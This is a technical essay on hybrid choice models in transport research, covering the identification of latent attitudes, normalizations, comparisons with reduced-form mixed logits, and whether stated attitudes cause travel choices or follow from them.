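Two indicators give only one covariance, $a\sigma^2 = 0.8$, for two unknowns, the loading $a$ and the attitude's variance $\sigma^2$. A loading of 0.8 with a variance of 1 fits perfectly, and so does a loading of 0.4 with a variance of 2. If each answer has a variance of 2, the attitude can't contribute more than 2 to either variance, so $a$ must lie between 0.4 and 2.5. More data on the same two answers would not narrow that range.

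Observed characteristics can supply the missing information. If education affects the two answers only through the attitude, then $a$ is its effect on the second answer divided by its effect on the first. If education lowered the first answer by 0.5 and the second by 0.4, the loading would again be 0.8.

In a model with several latent variables, the meaning of each one is also ambiguous, because a researcher can replace two attitudes with two different mixtures of them that fit the data equally well. Bhat and Dubey's conditions for identification therefore include that each latent variable has at least one indicator that loads on it alone. Such indicators could be hard to find in critiques that discuss several qualities at once.

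### The choice as a third measurement

A person's choice also reflects her attitude, so when there are only two indicators, the utility of the car can replace the missing third. Its covariance is $\beta\sigma^2$ with the first indicator and $a\beta\sigma^2$ with the second, so dividing the second covariance by the first gives $a$.

If $\beta$ is zero, both covariances are zero whatever the value of $a$, and the method fails completely. It is already unreliable when $\beta$ is merely small. Suppose that $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $a = 0.8$, and that sampling error can move each covariance by up to 0.02 in either direction:

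| $\beta$ | Covariance with first answer | Covariance with second answer | Possible estimates of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.50 to 1.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.29 to 2.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.016 | any positive value |

Sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, so estimating $a$ with the same precision would take roughly 144 times as many people when $\beta$ is 0.05 as when it is 0.60.

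Estimating $\beta$ raises a related problem, because a variable such as education can affect choices both directly and through the attitude. Suppose that education lowers the car-centric attitude by 0.5, and that highly educated people value driving at 5 francs less than others do. If education affects driving only through the attitude, $\beta$ is 10. But if education also has a direct effect of −5 francs, $\beta$ is 0, and if the direct effect is +5 francs, $\beta$ is 20. Bhat and Dubey report that most earlier studies had avoided the problem by using different variables to explain the attitude and the utilities. The covariance between answers and choices among people with the same education could also identify $\beta$. In 2014, Bhat and Dubey knew of no general and convenient rules for when this works, and called identification in these models an open research area.

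The question apparently remained open eight years later, when Budziński and Czajkowski wrote that the exact conditions for identifying a hybrid choice model were not yet known and that researchers must examine each case separately. They rely on a necessary condition from the literature on structural equations, that each latent variable should affect at least two other variables. The two-indicator example above meets that condition and still isn't identified. They also generated artificial data to confirm that one of their models, with two latent variables and only two indicators, was identified and gave stable results.

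### Identified in theory, but not in practice

A model is theoretically identified if an unlimited amount of data would leave only one possible set of parameter values. Whether it is empirically identified depends on how well a particular dataset can estimate those values. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, the two-indicator model is theoretically identified, but estimates from a survey of ordinary size could be very far from the true values.

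Vij and Walker (2024), in *Hybrid choice models: the identification problem*, split the model into a choice model that treats the latent variables as observed and a second part that contains the structural and measurement equations. They combine the known identification rules for each part into conditions that are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails them may still be identified. In the two-indicator example, the measurement part is not identified on its own, but the whole model is identified as long as the attitude affects the choice.

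Raveau, Yáñez and Ortúzar (2012), in *Practical and empirical identifiability of hybrid discrete choice models*, generated artificial data and checked whether estimation recovered the true parameters. They found serious problems when they used arbitrary values for the normalization and when the data varied little. These problems affected the parameters of the latent variables more than those of the choice model. Contrary to common practice, they recommend fixing the variances in the structural equations instead of the loadings.

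In theory, any nonzero value for the reference loading gives an equivalent model, so the choice of value should not matter. When it does, one possible cause is a weak reference indicator. Suppose that, with the attitude's variance at 1, the reference answer has a true loading of only 0.05 and another answer has a loading of 1. Setting the reference loading to 1 turns the other loading into 20. But if sampling error shifts the estimate of the weak loading to 0.03 or 0.07, the other loading becomes about 33 or 14. Fixing the variance instead avoids dividing by a number close to zero. The Swiss reference statement was a safe choice for this reason, but the statement about productive travel time would have been a bad one.

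Some failures may come from the search for the maximum rather than from the data. Sohn (2017), in *An Expectation-Maximization Algorithm to Estimate the Integrated Choice and Latent Variable Model*, argues that the usual method, which approximates the likelihood with random draws, doesn't properly reproduce the true coefficients, especially when the data are cross-sectional. Sohn instead repeats two steps. The first weights the possible values of each person's attitude by how well they fit that person's answers and choices under the current estimates. The second uses those weights to update the estimates with a linear regression, a choice model and a model of ordered answers. This recovered the true coefficients in simulations, which is good evidence that the usual method has a numerical problem. But expectation-maximization still maximizes the likelihood, so it can't find a unique solution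 where the likelihood is flat. If the attitude has no effect on the choice, the two-indicator model remains unidentified under any algorithm.

### When a normalization isn't harmless

Bierlaire and colleagues describe normalization as a matter of convention, with no effect on conclusions about behaviour. Economists who study how children acquire skills have found that this is not always true. They treat skill as a latent variable that grows with earlier skill and with parents' investment, and they measure it with test scores. Freyberger (2025), in *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models*, gives what he believes is the first formal definition of a normalization. Let $T_0$ be the set of parameter values that fit the distribution of the data, $T_N$ the values that a restriction permits, and $g(\tau)$ the quantity the researcher wants to know. The restriction is a normalization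 with respect to $g$ if, whatever the true parameters are,

$$\{g(\tau) : \tau \in T_0 \cap T_N\} = \{g(\tau) : \tau \in T_0\}.$$

A restriction is a normalization with respect to $g$ only if imposing it does not change which values of $g$ are possible. The same restriction can therefore be a normalization for one quantity but not for another. For example, fixing the Swiss reference loading at −1 is a normalization with respect to the probability of driving, but not with respect to $\beta$.

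In Freyberger's example, log skill next period is 0.5 times log skill now plus 0.5 times log investment. The test score is 12 times log skill, as if someone had recorded years of education in months. A researcher who follows common practice and sets the loading to 1 will estimate an investment coefficient of 6 instead of 0.5. She might then report that 1% more investment raises skill by 6%.

Another common approach sets the loading to 1 only in the first period and requires the coefficients on skill and investment to add up to 1 in every period. In the same example, where the true effect of investment is 0.5 throughout, the investment coefficient then starts at 0.923 and falls to 0.515 by the fifth period. This makes early investment look more valuable than later investment, even though both sets of parameters generate identical test scores.

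Freyberger shows that other results don't depend on the unit, including how investment changes a child's rank in the distribution of skills. In this model, the best timing of investment doesn't depend on the unit either if the goal is to maximize average log skill, but it can if the goal is to maximize average skill itself.

In these examples, the restriction at least fits the data. With another popular formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, it usually doesn't. In its simplest form, this formula is

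$$\theta_{t+1} = \left(\gamma_1\theta_t^{\,s} + \gamma_2 I_t^{\,s}\right)^{1/s},$$

where $\theta_t$ is skill, $I_t$ is investment and $s$ is a parameter to estimate. Skill and investment have the same exponent. Treating a test score of 12 times log skill as log skill itself amounts to replacing $\theta$ with $\theta^{12}$. In terms of this new variable, skill has the exponent $s/12$ while investment still has $s$, so the formula no longer has the CES form. The data therefore determine the loading, and setting it to 1 is an error unless it happens to be 1. Del Bono, Kinsler and Pavan (2022), in *Identification of dynamic latent factor models of skill formation with translog production*, reach a similar conclusion about the effects of investment when researchers express them in terms of an outcome such as adult earnings. With a more flexible formula the choice of unit makes no difference to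 these effects, but with CES the standard normalizations bias them.

Freyberger proposes estimating the loading. That solves the problem if skill follows a CES function, but the information about the unit then comes from the assumed functional form.

The Swiss model is linear in the attitude and has intercepts that absorb any shift, so its normalizations don't affect the predicted choices. With a small change to the model, they could. Suppose that concern for the environment changes the weight people put on emissions, so that utility contains $\beta z$ times emissions. If emissions also have their own coefficient, moving the origin of $z$ changes only that coefficient. Without that coefficient, someone with $z = 0$ is indifferent to emissions, so the choice of origin is an assumption about who is indifferent.

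Comparisons over time need an assumption too. Freyberger notes that researchers can't distinguish between all children getting smarter and the tests getting easier. Similarly, if agreement with all nine Swiss statements shifted between two surveys, the public might have become less attached to cars, or people might have started to read the statements differently. Using the same reference statement in both years, with the same intercept and loading, assumes that any change in the answers to it reflects a change in attitude.

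### A latent-class alternative

Vij and Hess (2026), in *Posterior inference of attitude-behaviour relationships using latent class choice models*, propose doing without latent attitudes, which they say avoids identification issues. They assume that the population consists of a few hidden classes, each with its own tastes, and estimate these from the choices alone. They then calculate the probability that each person belongs to each class, given that person's choices. In the earlier example, where car lovers drive with probability 0.8 and the other half of the population with probability 0.4, someone who drives on all three occasions is a car lover with probability $0.512/(0.512+0.064)$, or 0.89. They calculate each class's average answer to each attitude question, weighting people by these probabilities, and also regress the probabilities on all the answers together.

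One of their studies covers 996 Australian employees, who each made eight choices between jobs with different pay and rights to work remotely. The model has four classes. Two of them, which together make up just over half the sample, place no significant value on being allowed to work from home some days, while the keenest class values it at about 25,700 dollars a year. The two indifferent classes differ in their attitudes, as one sees less benefit for productivity and wellbeing and the other worries more about relations at work. The worried class averages 4.69 on a seven-point scale for the statement that working from home would harm the relationship with their supervisor, compared with 3.32 in the keenest class.

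Keeping the statements separate avoids losing ones that are relevant to the choice. A factor analysis can drop these because it selects statements by how they correlate with one another. In a second study, of 2,147 people in Britain choosing between COVID-19 vaccines, Vij and Hess also built a hybrid model, using a factor analysis to group 12 statements into latent variables. Five statements fit neither of the two resulting factors and were dropped. One of them, that healthcare should be free for all, helped to distinguish people who insisted on a free vaccine from people willing to pay.

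The method needs no unit, origin or loading for an attitude, so those identification problems disappear. But a class is also a latent variable. Which class is numbered first is arbitrary, as the sign of an attitude is, and the researcher still needs enough measurements, here repeated choices, to separate one class from another. In the car lovers example without any attitude questions, if each person makes one trip, the researcher learns only that 60% drive. If each makes two trips, she also learns that 40% drive both times. Two equal classes that drive 80% and 40% of the time would fit these figures, but so would a fifth of people always driving and the rest driving half the time. Separating the two cases takes a third trip, just as it takes a third measurement with attitude questions, because 28.8% would drive all three times in the first case and 30% in the second.

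The Australian employees made eight choices each and the British respondents six, which was enough for the method. A survey of one trip per person would provide very little information. Latent classes have known difficulties even with repeated choices, so Vij and Hess tried many starting values, and they report that the results were stable across them. In the Australian study they also prevented the coefficients on pay and remote work from becoming negative, and they report that this made no material difference to the classes. They chose four classes over five because one statistical criterion favoured four, although another favoured five.

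Uncertainty about who belongs to which class also pulls the classes' average answers closer together. Suppose that car lovers average 5 on some statement and everyone else averages 3, and that answers and choices are related only through the class. However large the sample, the weighted averages would be about 4.7 and 3.3 with eight choices per person, and 4.4 and 3.6 with three. Vij and Hess checked the effect of uncertainty in the estimated parameters and found little change, but the averages would be pulled together even if those parameters were known exactly.

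Elsewhere in the paper, Vij and Hess describe the method's results as associations, say that it is not a new identification strategy, and recommend it as a complement to hybrid models. Their two studies do not show it succeeding where a hybrid model was unidentified. The hybrid models in both studies converged reliably once they were properly specified, and gave almost the same results as a simpler model that used factor scores.

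## What stated attitudes add to predictions of choice

The hybrid models and the factor-score models that Vij and Hess compared both used the answers to the attitude questions. Vij and Walker (2016), in *How, when and why integrated choice and latent variable models are latently useful*, compare hybrid models with choice models that ignore those answers. They show that a model without the answers can fit choices at least as well as a hybrid model, unless the forecaster also has attitude answers from the people whose choices she wants to predict. Several earlier studies had reported that hybrid models fit better.

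### Substituting the attitude away

In the joint estimates for the Swiss travellers, a high level of education lowers the car-centric attitude by 0.53, and each unit of the attitude adds 9.79 francs to the utility of the car. A high level of education therefore lowers the utility of the car by 5.2 francs. A model without the attitude could include education directly in the utility of the car, with a coefficient of −5.2, and education would have the same effect on the predictions.

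To show that this works in general, Vij and Walker write the model with matrices. Let $u_n$ be the list of utilities that person $n$ gets from the options, $x_n$ the observed variables and $z_n$ the latent ones. Then

$$u_n = Bx_n + \Gamma z_n + \varepsilon_n, \qquad z_n = Ax_n + \nu_n.$$

$B$ contains the direct effects of the observed variables on utility, $\Gamma$ the effects of the latent variables, and $A$ the coefficients of the structural equations. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

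$$u_n = (B + \Gamma A)\,x_n + \Gamma\nu_n + \varepsilon_n.$$

The latent variables have disappeared. What remains is the reduced form, a choice model in which the observed variables have the coefficients

$$T = B + \Gamma A$$

and utility has an extra random term, $\Gamma\nu_n$. This term is normal because $\nu_n$ is, so the reduced form is a mixed logit. In the Swiss model, the extra term has a standard deviation of 10 francs.

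For any values of the hybrid model's parameters, some mixed logit gives exactly the same choice probabilities. The reverse isn't always true, because a hybrid model may restrict which values of $T$ are possible. The hybrid model has to fit both the answers and the choices. The mixed logit therefore fits the choices in the estimation data at least as well as the hybrid model does. On new data the hybrid model may predict choices better, because accuracy there also depends on how precisely each model estimates its coefficients.

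The same substitution works when an attitude changes the weight that people put on an attribute such as cost, but the reduced form is then harder to find because it contains products of characteristics and attributes, such as education times cost. Ten characteristics and five attributes give 50 such products, whereas a model with one attitude has only about 15 coefficients, ten to explain the attitude and five for its effects on the weights. A researcher who didn't model the attitude might never try the right combination of products. Vij and Walker accept this as a legitimate reason to use a hybrid model.

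### Simulated cyclists

Vij and Walker checked the algebra on simulated data on bicycle ownership. Utility depended on age and on two latent variables, concern for the environment and susceptibility to peer influence. Age affected both latent variables, gender affected only concern for the environment, and each latent variable had one indicator. They generated 100 datasets at each of four sample sizes, from 100 to 1,000 people. They fitted the true hybrid model and its reduced form to each dataset, then used both to predict the choices in another dataset of the same size.

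The reduced form fitted the data as well as the hybrid model did, even though a hybrid model had generated them. At every sample size, the average gap in log-likelihood was insignificant even at the 10% level, on both the original and the new data. The tests make a real gap hard to detect, because the t-statistics appear to divide the average gap by its standard deviation across the 100 datasets instead of by its standard error, which is much smaller. But the algebra doesn't depend on these tests, and Vij and Walker attribute the remaining gaps to the random draws used in estimation.

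Vij and Walker list published comparisons that favoured hybrid models, including the study of rail security by Daly and colleagues. In each, they say, the rival choice model left out observed variables that the hybrid model used to explain its latent variables. They reproduced the effect by removing age from the mixed logit but not from the hybrid model. The hybrid model then fitted clearly better, with t-statistics of 3.72 on the original data and 3.62 on the new data. The whole improvement came from knowing people's ages, though someone who saw only these figures might attribute it to attitudes.

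The Swiss results may contain a small example of the same problem. The sequential model includes information about education and parents that the plain logit omits, so even the tiny gain in fit from adding the attitude sequentially may come from those characteristics rather than from the attitude itself.

Some researchers had defended leaving variables out on the grounds that they were significant in the hybrid model but not in the choice model. Vij and Walker constructed a dataset of 100 people to show how this can happen. The true direct effect of age on utility was −0.83. Age also raised concern for the environment by 0.30, with an effect on utility of 0.90, and raised susceptibility to peer influence by 0.80, with an effect of 0.70. The total effect was therefore

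$$-0.83 + (0.90 \times 0.30) + (0.70 \times 0.80) = 0.$$

In the hybrid model, age was significant in all three places it appeared. In the reduced form its p-value was 0.44, as expected if its effects cancel out. Dropping it lowered the log-likelihood by only 0.3, from −66.99 to −67.29. Leaving out an insignificant variable can't change the fit significantly.

A hybrid model can also fit worse than its reduced form. In another experiment, Vij and Walker fitted a hybrid model in which age and gender affected bicycle ownership only through concern for the environment. Its choice equation had two parameters to estimate, while the reduced form, a mixed logit, had three. The hybrid model fitted the choices slightly worse on the original data, but about equally well on new data.

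### Predictions that use the answers

Stated attitudes can improve predictions when the forecaster has the answers of the people whose choices she wants to predict. In the car-lover example, 45% of people agree with the statement praising cars, and 32% both agree and drive. Someone who agrees therefore drives with probability $0.32/0.45$, or 0.71, and someone who disagrees drives with probability $0.28/0.55$, or 0.51. Without the answer, the best estimate of that probability is 0.60 for both.

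With a continuous attitude, the calculation is the same. The forecaster divides the joint likelihood of the choice and the answers by the likelihood of the answers alone:

$$P_n(i \mid I_n) = \frac{\int P_n(i \mid z)\left[\prod_\ell g_\ell(I_{n\ell} \mid z)\right] f(z \mid w_n)\,dz}{\int \left[\prod_\ell g_\ell(I_{n\ell} \mid z)\right] f(z \mid w_n)\,dz}.$$

Stated attitudes improve predictions of choice less when the observed variables already predict the attitudes well. Vij and Walker predicted bicycle ownership with a hybrid model, which uses answers to attitude questions, and with a reduced-form mixed logit, which does not. The hybrid model was not significantly better when both models included age. They then removed age from both. With 1,000 people in each dataset, the hybrid model fitted the choices better than the mixed logit in all but one of the 100 datasets, and its advantage was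 also significant on new data (t = 2.23). Age affected both attitudes, so the answers supplied some of the information lost by removing it.

The mixed logit in this experiment had no access to the answers. A choice model with the answers entered directly in the utility formula would have had the same information as the hybrid model, but also the measurement error and endogeneity problems described earlier. The experiment therefore measures the value of the answers more than the value of the hybrid model's structure.

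The Swiss travellers are a good real example of when to use answers, because their recorded characteristics explain so little of the attitude. Bierlaire and colleagues do not report how well the joint model predicts choices from the answers, but their log-likelihoods imply a lower limit. The joint log-likelihood, −13,512.63, is the log-likelihood of the answers plus that of the choices given the answers. The log-likelihood of the answers can't exceed −13,029.98, the best fit of the model without choices. The log-likelihood of the choices given the answers must therefore be at least −482.65, 26 points better than the plain logit.

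| Model | Log-likelihood of the choices | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | −508.62 | 56.4% |
| Attitude added sequentially, answers not used to predict | −507.57 | 56.5% |
| Joint model, answers used to predict | at least −482.65 | at least 58.1% |

The last column shows the geometric mean over the 889 travellers. A gain of 26 points is far too large to be chance, but it raises the typical probability by less than two percentage points. The gain could be smaller for new travellers, because these figures come from the travellers used to fit the models.

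A person's earlier choices can help predict her later ones, just as her answers to attitude questions can. *Flexibility without foresight* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2025) compares mixed logit models, which let tastes vary at random between people, with simpler models that do not. It uses 11,346 trips by 400 people in a GPS survey, along with the British vaccine choices that Vij and Hess also studied. On the trip data, a mixed logit fitted much better than a plain logit, raising the log-likelihood from −3,789 to −2,605. But for people whose trips were not used to fit the models, the plain logit gave a higher average probability to the options they chose.

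The car lovers show how both results can be true. Suppose each person makes three trips. A model with two equal groups, who drive 80% and 40% of the time, correctly predicts that 28.8% of people will drive on all three. A model in which everyone drives 60% of the time predicts only 21.6%. The two-group model fits the sequences better because it accounts for the similarity among one person's trips. But for a single trip by a stranger, both models predict a 60% chance of driving. The two-group model predicts a single trip better only when the forecaster knows something about the person. If she drove on three earlier trips, for example, its prediction rises to 76%.

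Hess and van Cranenburgh found the same pattern in real data. When they used each person's earlier choices to predict one more choice by that person, the models with random tastes improved substantially and predicted better than the simpler ones.

The answers also add less to a prediction when earlier choices are known. For someone whose earlier choices are unknown, agreeing with the statement praising cars raises the predicted probability of driving from 0.60 to 0.71. For someone who has already driven three times, agreeing raises it only from 0.76 to 0.79.

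The evidence against random tastes in forecasts for new people is less one-sided than Hess and van Cranenburgh suggest. On the vaccine data, the models without random tastes had the largest errors in predicting the overall shares of free, paid and no vaccination among new people. Their main measure, the average probability given to the chosen option, also rewards overconfidence. If 60% of people drive, a model that correctly gives driving a probability of 0.6 scores $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, while one that gives it a probability of 1 scores 0.6. Their theoretical point, that a forecaster who knows nothing about a person's tastes has to average over everybody's, doesn't depend on this measure.

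A standard reward model has to score new responses that no annotator has commented on, like a forecaster who has to predict people's choices without their stated attitudes. (Critiques that a reward model writes itself raise different questions.) If the network is flexible enough to represent the reduced form, annotators' critiques can improve its scores only by helping it learn better parameters from limited data.

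### Direct and indirect effects

A hybrid model can suggest a better reduced form, and it can also separate effects that the reduced form combines. In Vij and Walker's main simulation, the true direct effect of age on the utility of owning a bicycle was −0.45. Age also raised both latent variables, which made a bicycle more attractive, so its total effect was +0.38. With 1,000 people per dataset, the hybrid estimates averaged −0.47 for the direct effect and 0.38 for the total. The mixed logit estimates also averaged 0.38 for the total, but that model can't estimate the direct effect because it contains only the total effect, $T$.

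A planner's choice between these numbers depends on why age and attitudes are related. Suppose she wants to know how an ageing population will affect bicycle ownership. If people become more concerned about the environment as they get older, she needs the total effect, and ownership will rise. But older people might be more concerned only because of when they were born. In that case people's attitudes would not change as they aged, so only the direct effect would apply, and ownership would fall. The hybrid model and its reduced form give the same forecast in the first case, but in the second the reduced form wrongly predicts a rise.

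A survey taken at a single time can't show which explanation is correct. Vij and Walker leave this to the analyst's judgment. They reply to critics of causal claims from hybrid models that ordinary choice models face similar problems. Separating direct from indirect effects also relies on the covariance between answers and choices, and therefore on conditional independence. Vij and Walker generated their simulated data in a way that satisfied that assumption.

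A hybrid model can also correct for errors in an observed variable. In another of their simulations, the survey recorded people's ages with error but also contained an indicator related to true age, such as income. The true effect of age was 0.30. The mixed logit gave an average estimate of 0.20, while the hybrid model, which treated true age as a latent variable, recovered 0.30 with only 100 people. The mixed logit's estimate was a third too low because a recorded difference of three age groups corresponded, on average, to a true difference of two.

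A coefficient of 0.20 is appropriate for predicting the choices of people whose ages contain the same kind of error. The correction matters for predicting what would happen if people really became older. As with direct and indirect effects, the hybrid model better predicts the effects of a change, even though it doesn't predict choices any better under existing conditions.

The reduced form can't be used to answer questions about changing the latent variable itself. Vij and Walker give the example of a television campaign against speeding. One advertisement shows a driver's partner and friend disapproving of how he drives, and another shows drivers under pressure from traffic, lateness and an impatient van driver behind them. If a model showed that other people's disapproval influenced speeding much more than drivers' sense of control, the authorities could give the first advertisement more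 airtime. This would be good advice only if changing the attitude changed the behaviour.

### Precision and sample size

Vij and Walker find that attitude questions make estimates of the total effects $T$ more precise only when the hybrid model imposes restrictions that the reduced form lacks. Researchers had widely believed that these questions improve precision by adding information about each person.

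Suppose that age and gender affect bicycle ownership only through concern for the environment. If $\gamma$ is the effect of that concern on utility, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the effects of age and gender on the concern, the total effects are

$$\tau_{\text{age}} = \gamma a_1, \qquad \tau_{\text{gender}} = \gamma a_2.$$

The answers alone are enough to estimate $a_1$ and $a_2$, so the choices are needed only to estimate $\gamma$. In the reduced form, the choices are needed to estimate both total effects separately. In Vij and Walker's simulations of this case with 1,000 people, the standard error for age was 0.04 in the hybrid model and 0.06 in the mixed logit, and for gender it was 0.13 and 0.19. The hybrid model's estimates had about half the variance, so the mixed logit would have needed roughly twice as many people to be equally precise.

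This advantage disappeared in the model with two latent variables and a direct effect of age. That model uses all of the covariance between answers and choices to separate the direct and indirect effects of age, so none is left to improve the estimate of the total effect. With 1,000 people, the standard error for age was 0.06 in both models.

The restriction that adds precision also introduces bias if it is false. If age did have a direct effect on owning a bicycle, the simpler hybrid model would force age's total effect towards the pattern in the answers to the attitude questions, and could produce a wrong estimate with a small standard error.

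There is little evidence from real data. Vij and Walker knew of only one relevant study of this kind of model, which concerned electric cars. Its 90% intervals for predicted probabilities averaged 17.3 percentage points wide with a hybrid model and 18.5 without one, a result they consider inconclusive. Vij and Hess call the gain in precision "largely theoretical" in their working-from-home study, because any reductions in standard errors were marginal and changed none of their conclusions. But they compared joint estimation with the two-step model that used factor scores. Both used the attitude questions, so the comparison gives little indication of how precise the estimates would have been without them.

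In small samples, the hybrid model can be much less precise than its reduced form, a mixed logit. In Vij and Walker's main simulation with 200 people, the standard error for the total effect of age was 0.17 in the hybrid model and 0.12 in the mixed logit. With 100 people, seven of the 100 datasets could not support the hybrid model, and its estimates of the direct effect averaged −9.77 instead of −0.45. The mixed logit's estimates of the total effect averaged 0.37, almost exactly the true value.

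## Attitudes that follow from choices or share their errors

*On the (im-)possibility of deriving transport policy implications from hybrid choice models* (Chorus and Kroesen, 2014) argues that these models usually can't show whether changing an attitude, for example with an advertisement against speeding, would change behaviour. Researchers who found a significant attitude in such a model routinely recommended campaigns to change it, and Chorus and Kroesen object to this. They object less to using the models to forecast the effect of a change in an observed variable, such as car ownership, that influences the attitude.

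### How attitudes and choices come to be related

An unmeasured trait may affect both the attitude and the choice. A person who dislikes being near strangers may rate public transport poorly and also drive to work. In a model that leaves out this dislike, the poor rating appears to explain the driving. But an advertisement that improved her rating would not reduce the dislike, so she might still drive. The Swiss survey included a question about discomfort near strangers, but no survey covers every such trait.

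Experience also changes attitudes. Someone who starts taking the bus finds out how comfortable it is, so her opinion of the bus is partly a result of her choice.

People also adjust their attitudes to justify what they do, according to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. Chorus and Kroesen cite studies in which car users overestimated how long a trip would take by public transport and underestimated how satisfied they would be with it. Annotators who explain a verdict after giving it might similarly adjust their attitudes to justify it.

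The car-lover example shows how little a single survey can reveal about whether attitudes cause choices or follow from them. In it, 60% of people drive, 45% agree with a statement praising cars, and 32% do both. Suppose instead that attitudes have no effect on travel and everyone drives with probability 0.6. Driving makes people fonder of cars, so 53.3% of drivers agree with the statement, compared with 32.5% of non-drivers. Then $0.6 \times 0.533 = 0.32$ of the population drives and agrees, and $0.4 \times 0.325 = 0.13$ agrees without driving, for a total of 45%. These figures match the original ones, and so do the predictions, since someone who agrees still drives with probability 0.71. But a campaign that stopped every car lover from loving cars would reduce driving from 60% to 40% in the original example and have no effect in this one.

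Asking about attitudes before presenting hypothetical choices doesn't solve the problem. Chorus and Kroesen point out that these surveys are useful only because respondents bring their real opinions and habits to them. Someone who has avoided buses for years brings both that habit and a dislike of buses, whichever question comes first. They say options that don't exist yet may be an exception.

Their remaining premise concerns the difference between comparing people and changing them. A survey that measures attitudes once can show that people with a higher opinion of public transport use it more, but not what anyone did after her opinion changed. The relation between people and the relation within one person can even have opposite signs. Kroesen and Chorus (2020) give the example of typing. Fast typists may make fewer typos than slow ones because they have had more practice, but each of them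 makes more typos when she speeds up. In other cases, such as height and reach, the two relations are the same. A child who grew ten inches could reach the same shelf as a child who was already ten inches taller. Chorus and Kroesen think travel time is more like height, because studies that follow people over time find that its effects within and between people are largely equivalent.

A drug trial can measure a drug's average effect by comparing different patients because chance decides who takes the drug. Opinions of buses aren't randomly assigned. Personality, experience and self-justification affect both those opinions and how people travel, so comparing people with different opinions is misleading. Following the same people over time would help, but a new job could still change someone's attitude and her commute at once.

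Chorus and Kroesen therefore suggest testing campaigns directly. Researchers would survey a sample, show the campaign to a random half, and survey everyone again. This would measure the effect of the campaign, but not necessarily of the attitude, since an advertisement can also remind people that a bus stops near their house. Without such data, Chorus and Kroesen recommend treating an attitude like age or income. A model could then forecast bus use for a different population that scores one point higher on the attitude, but not for the present population after a campaign raises everyone's score by one point.

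### Vij and Walker's reply

Vij and Walker call these concerns legitimate but say they apply to choice models in general. Observed variables can depend on choices too. A person who walks to buy groceries may go to a different shop than if she drove, yet models of travel choice routinely treat the destination as given. Longitudinal data would also improve models without latent variables, and econometricians have methods for handling endogenous variables in both kinds of model. Vij and Walker also argue that social norms and values change slowly, so short-term behaviour is much less likely to influence them than to influence attitudes and perceptions.

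Vij and Walker are right that observed variables can be endogenous too. Chorus and Kroesen make a similar point about travel time, noting that a person who loves public transport may choose to live near a station, which shortens her trips. But endogeneity is still a problem for models with latent variables, even if other models share it. Vij and Walker also claim that latent variables are no more likely to be endogenous than observed ones, which is wrong for surveys with hypothetical choices. In those surveys the researcher sets the fares and travel times, so the respondent's tastes can't influence them, but the researcher can't set the respondent's attitudes.

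The argument about stable values is better, but it rules out only reverse causation. Last year's commute can't have produced a value held since childhood, but the two can still have a common cause, such as growing up in a suburb without buses. A value that hasn't changed over years of commuting probably wouldn't change in response to an advertising campaign either, so it is an unpromising target for policy. Many hybrid models also don't include such values. Chorus and Kroesen's list of recent examples includes satisfaction with the commute, the perceived comfort of public transport, and willingness to walk or cycle.

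### Surveys that follow the same people

Researchers can study the direction of influence by measuring attitudes and behaviour twice. Let $a$ be a person's attitude to driving and $b$ the amount she drives, with subscripts for the first and second surveys. The cross-lagged panel model is

$$a_2 = s_a a_1 + p\,b_1 + e_a, \qquad b_2 = s_b b_1 + q\,a_1 + e_b.$$

If the coefficient $q$ is positive, then among people who drove equally far at the time of the first survey, those who liked driving more at that time were driving more by the second. The coefficient $p$ measures the reverse relation, from earlier driving to later attitudes. A standard hybrid choice model has no counterpart to $p$.

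Kroesen, Handy and Chorus (2017), in *Do attitudes cause behavior or vice versa*, fitted models of this kind to Dutch data. A conference abstract with the same title describes a sample of 1,376 people who completed surveys in both 2013 and 2014. For driving, cycling and public transport, attitudes and behaviour influenced each other, but behaviour affected attitudes much more than attitudes affected behaviour. People whose attitudes and behaviour didn't match were also more likely to change their attitudes than their behaviour.

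*Cross-sectional illusions* (Mehdizadeh, Marsden and Anable, 2026) reviews 24 studies of car use and ownership, five of which were panels that followed people over time. On average, a rise of one standard deviation in attitude went with a rise of 0.23 standard deviations in behaviour in one-time surveys and about 0.06 in panels. The review concludes that one-time surveys probably overestimate the effect of attitudes on behaviour.

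The gap is smaller than these figures suggest. A cross-lagged model holds earlier behaviour constant, so it leaves out any effect attitudes had already had on that behaviour. Mehdizadeh and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the averages with benchmarks from psychology, where a typical effect is 0.20 in one-time studies and 0.07 in cross-lagged models. By those standards, 0.23 is slightly above typical and 0.06 slightly below. The averages also include only statistically significant effects, so both are probably too high.

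The evidence on which direction is stronger is mixed. In four of the five panels, behaviour had the larger effect, with averages of 0.08 for behaviour on attitudes and 0.045 for attitudes on behaviour. *Investigating changes in within-person effects between attitudes and travel behaviour* (Faber, de Haas and colleagues, 2024) is the exception, with effects of 0.03 for behaviour on attitudes and 0.14 for attitudes on behaviour. Its panel deserves extra weight because it was the only one with more than two surveys. With just two, researchers can't properly separate changes within a person from stable differences between people, so the other four panels are open to part of Chorus and Kroesen's own objection. However, the Faber panel covers the COVID-19 pandemic, when travel was far from normal.

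Egner, Sundfør and Fyhri (2024), in *Bike Attitudes Predict Behaviour Change, more than Vice Versa*, also found that attitudes affected cycling more than cycling affected attitudes, among 972 Norwegians who answered two surveys about three months apart. In a second version of their model, cycling had no significant effect on attitudes. They suggest that their results differ from the Dutch ones because the interval was shorter and Norway has a lower rate of cycling. It's plausible that opinions take longer than three months to change in response to habits.

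There is therefore good evidence that attitudes and choices influence each other, which casts doubt on estimates from models that allow influence in only one direction. Which influence is stronger seems to depend on the setting and the time between surveys.

### How correlated errors distort the estimates

Shared causes and reverse causation both tend to create a correlation between the error in the attitude, $\omega$, and the error in utility, $\varepsilon$. For the Swiss travellers, the covariance between an answer and the utility of the car, among people with the same characteristics, becomes

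$$\text{Cov}(I_\ell, U_{\text{car}}) = \lambda_\ell\left[\beta\sigma^2 + \sigma\,\text{Cov}(\omega, \varepsilon_{\text{car}})\right].$$

The new term is proportional to the loading, so comparing the nine covariances with the loadings can't reveal it. If a model ignores the correlation, it estimates roughly $\beta + \text{Cov}(\omega, \varepsilon_{\text{car}})/\sigma$ instead of $\beta$.

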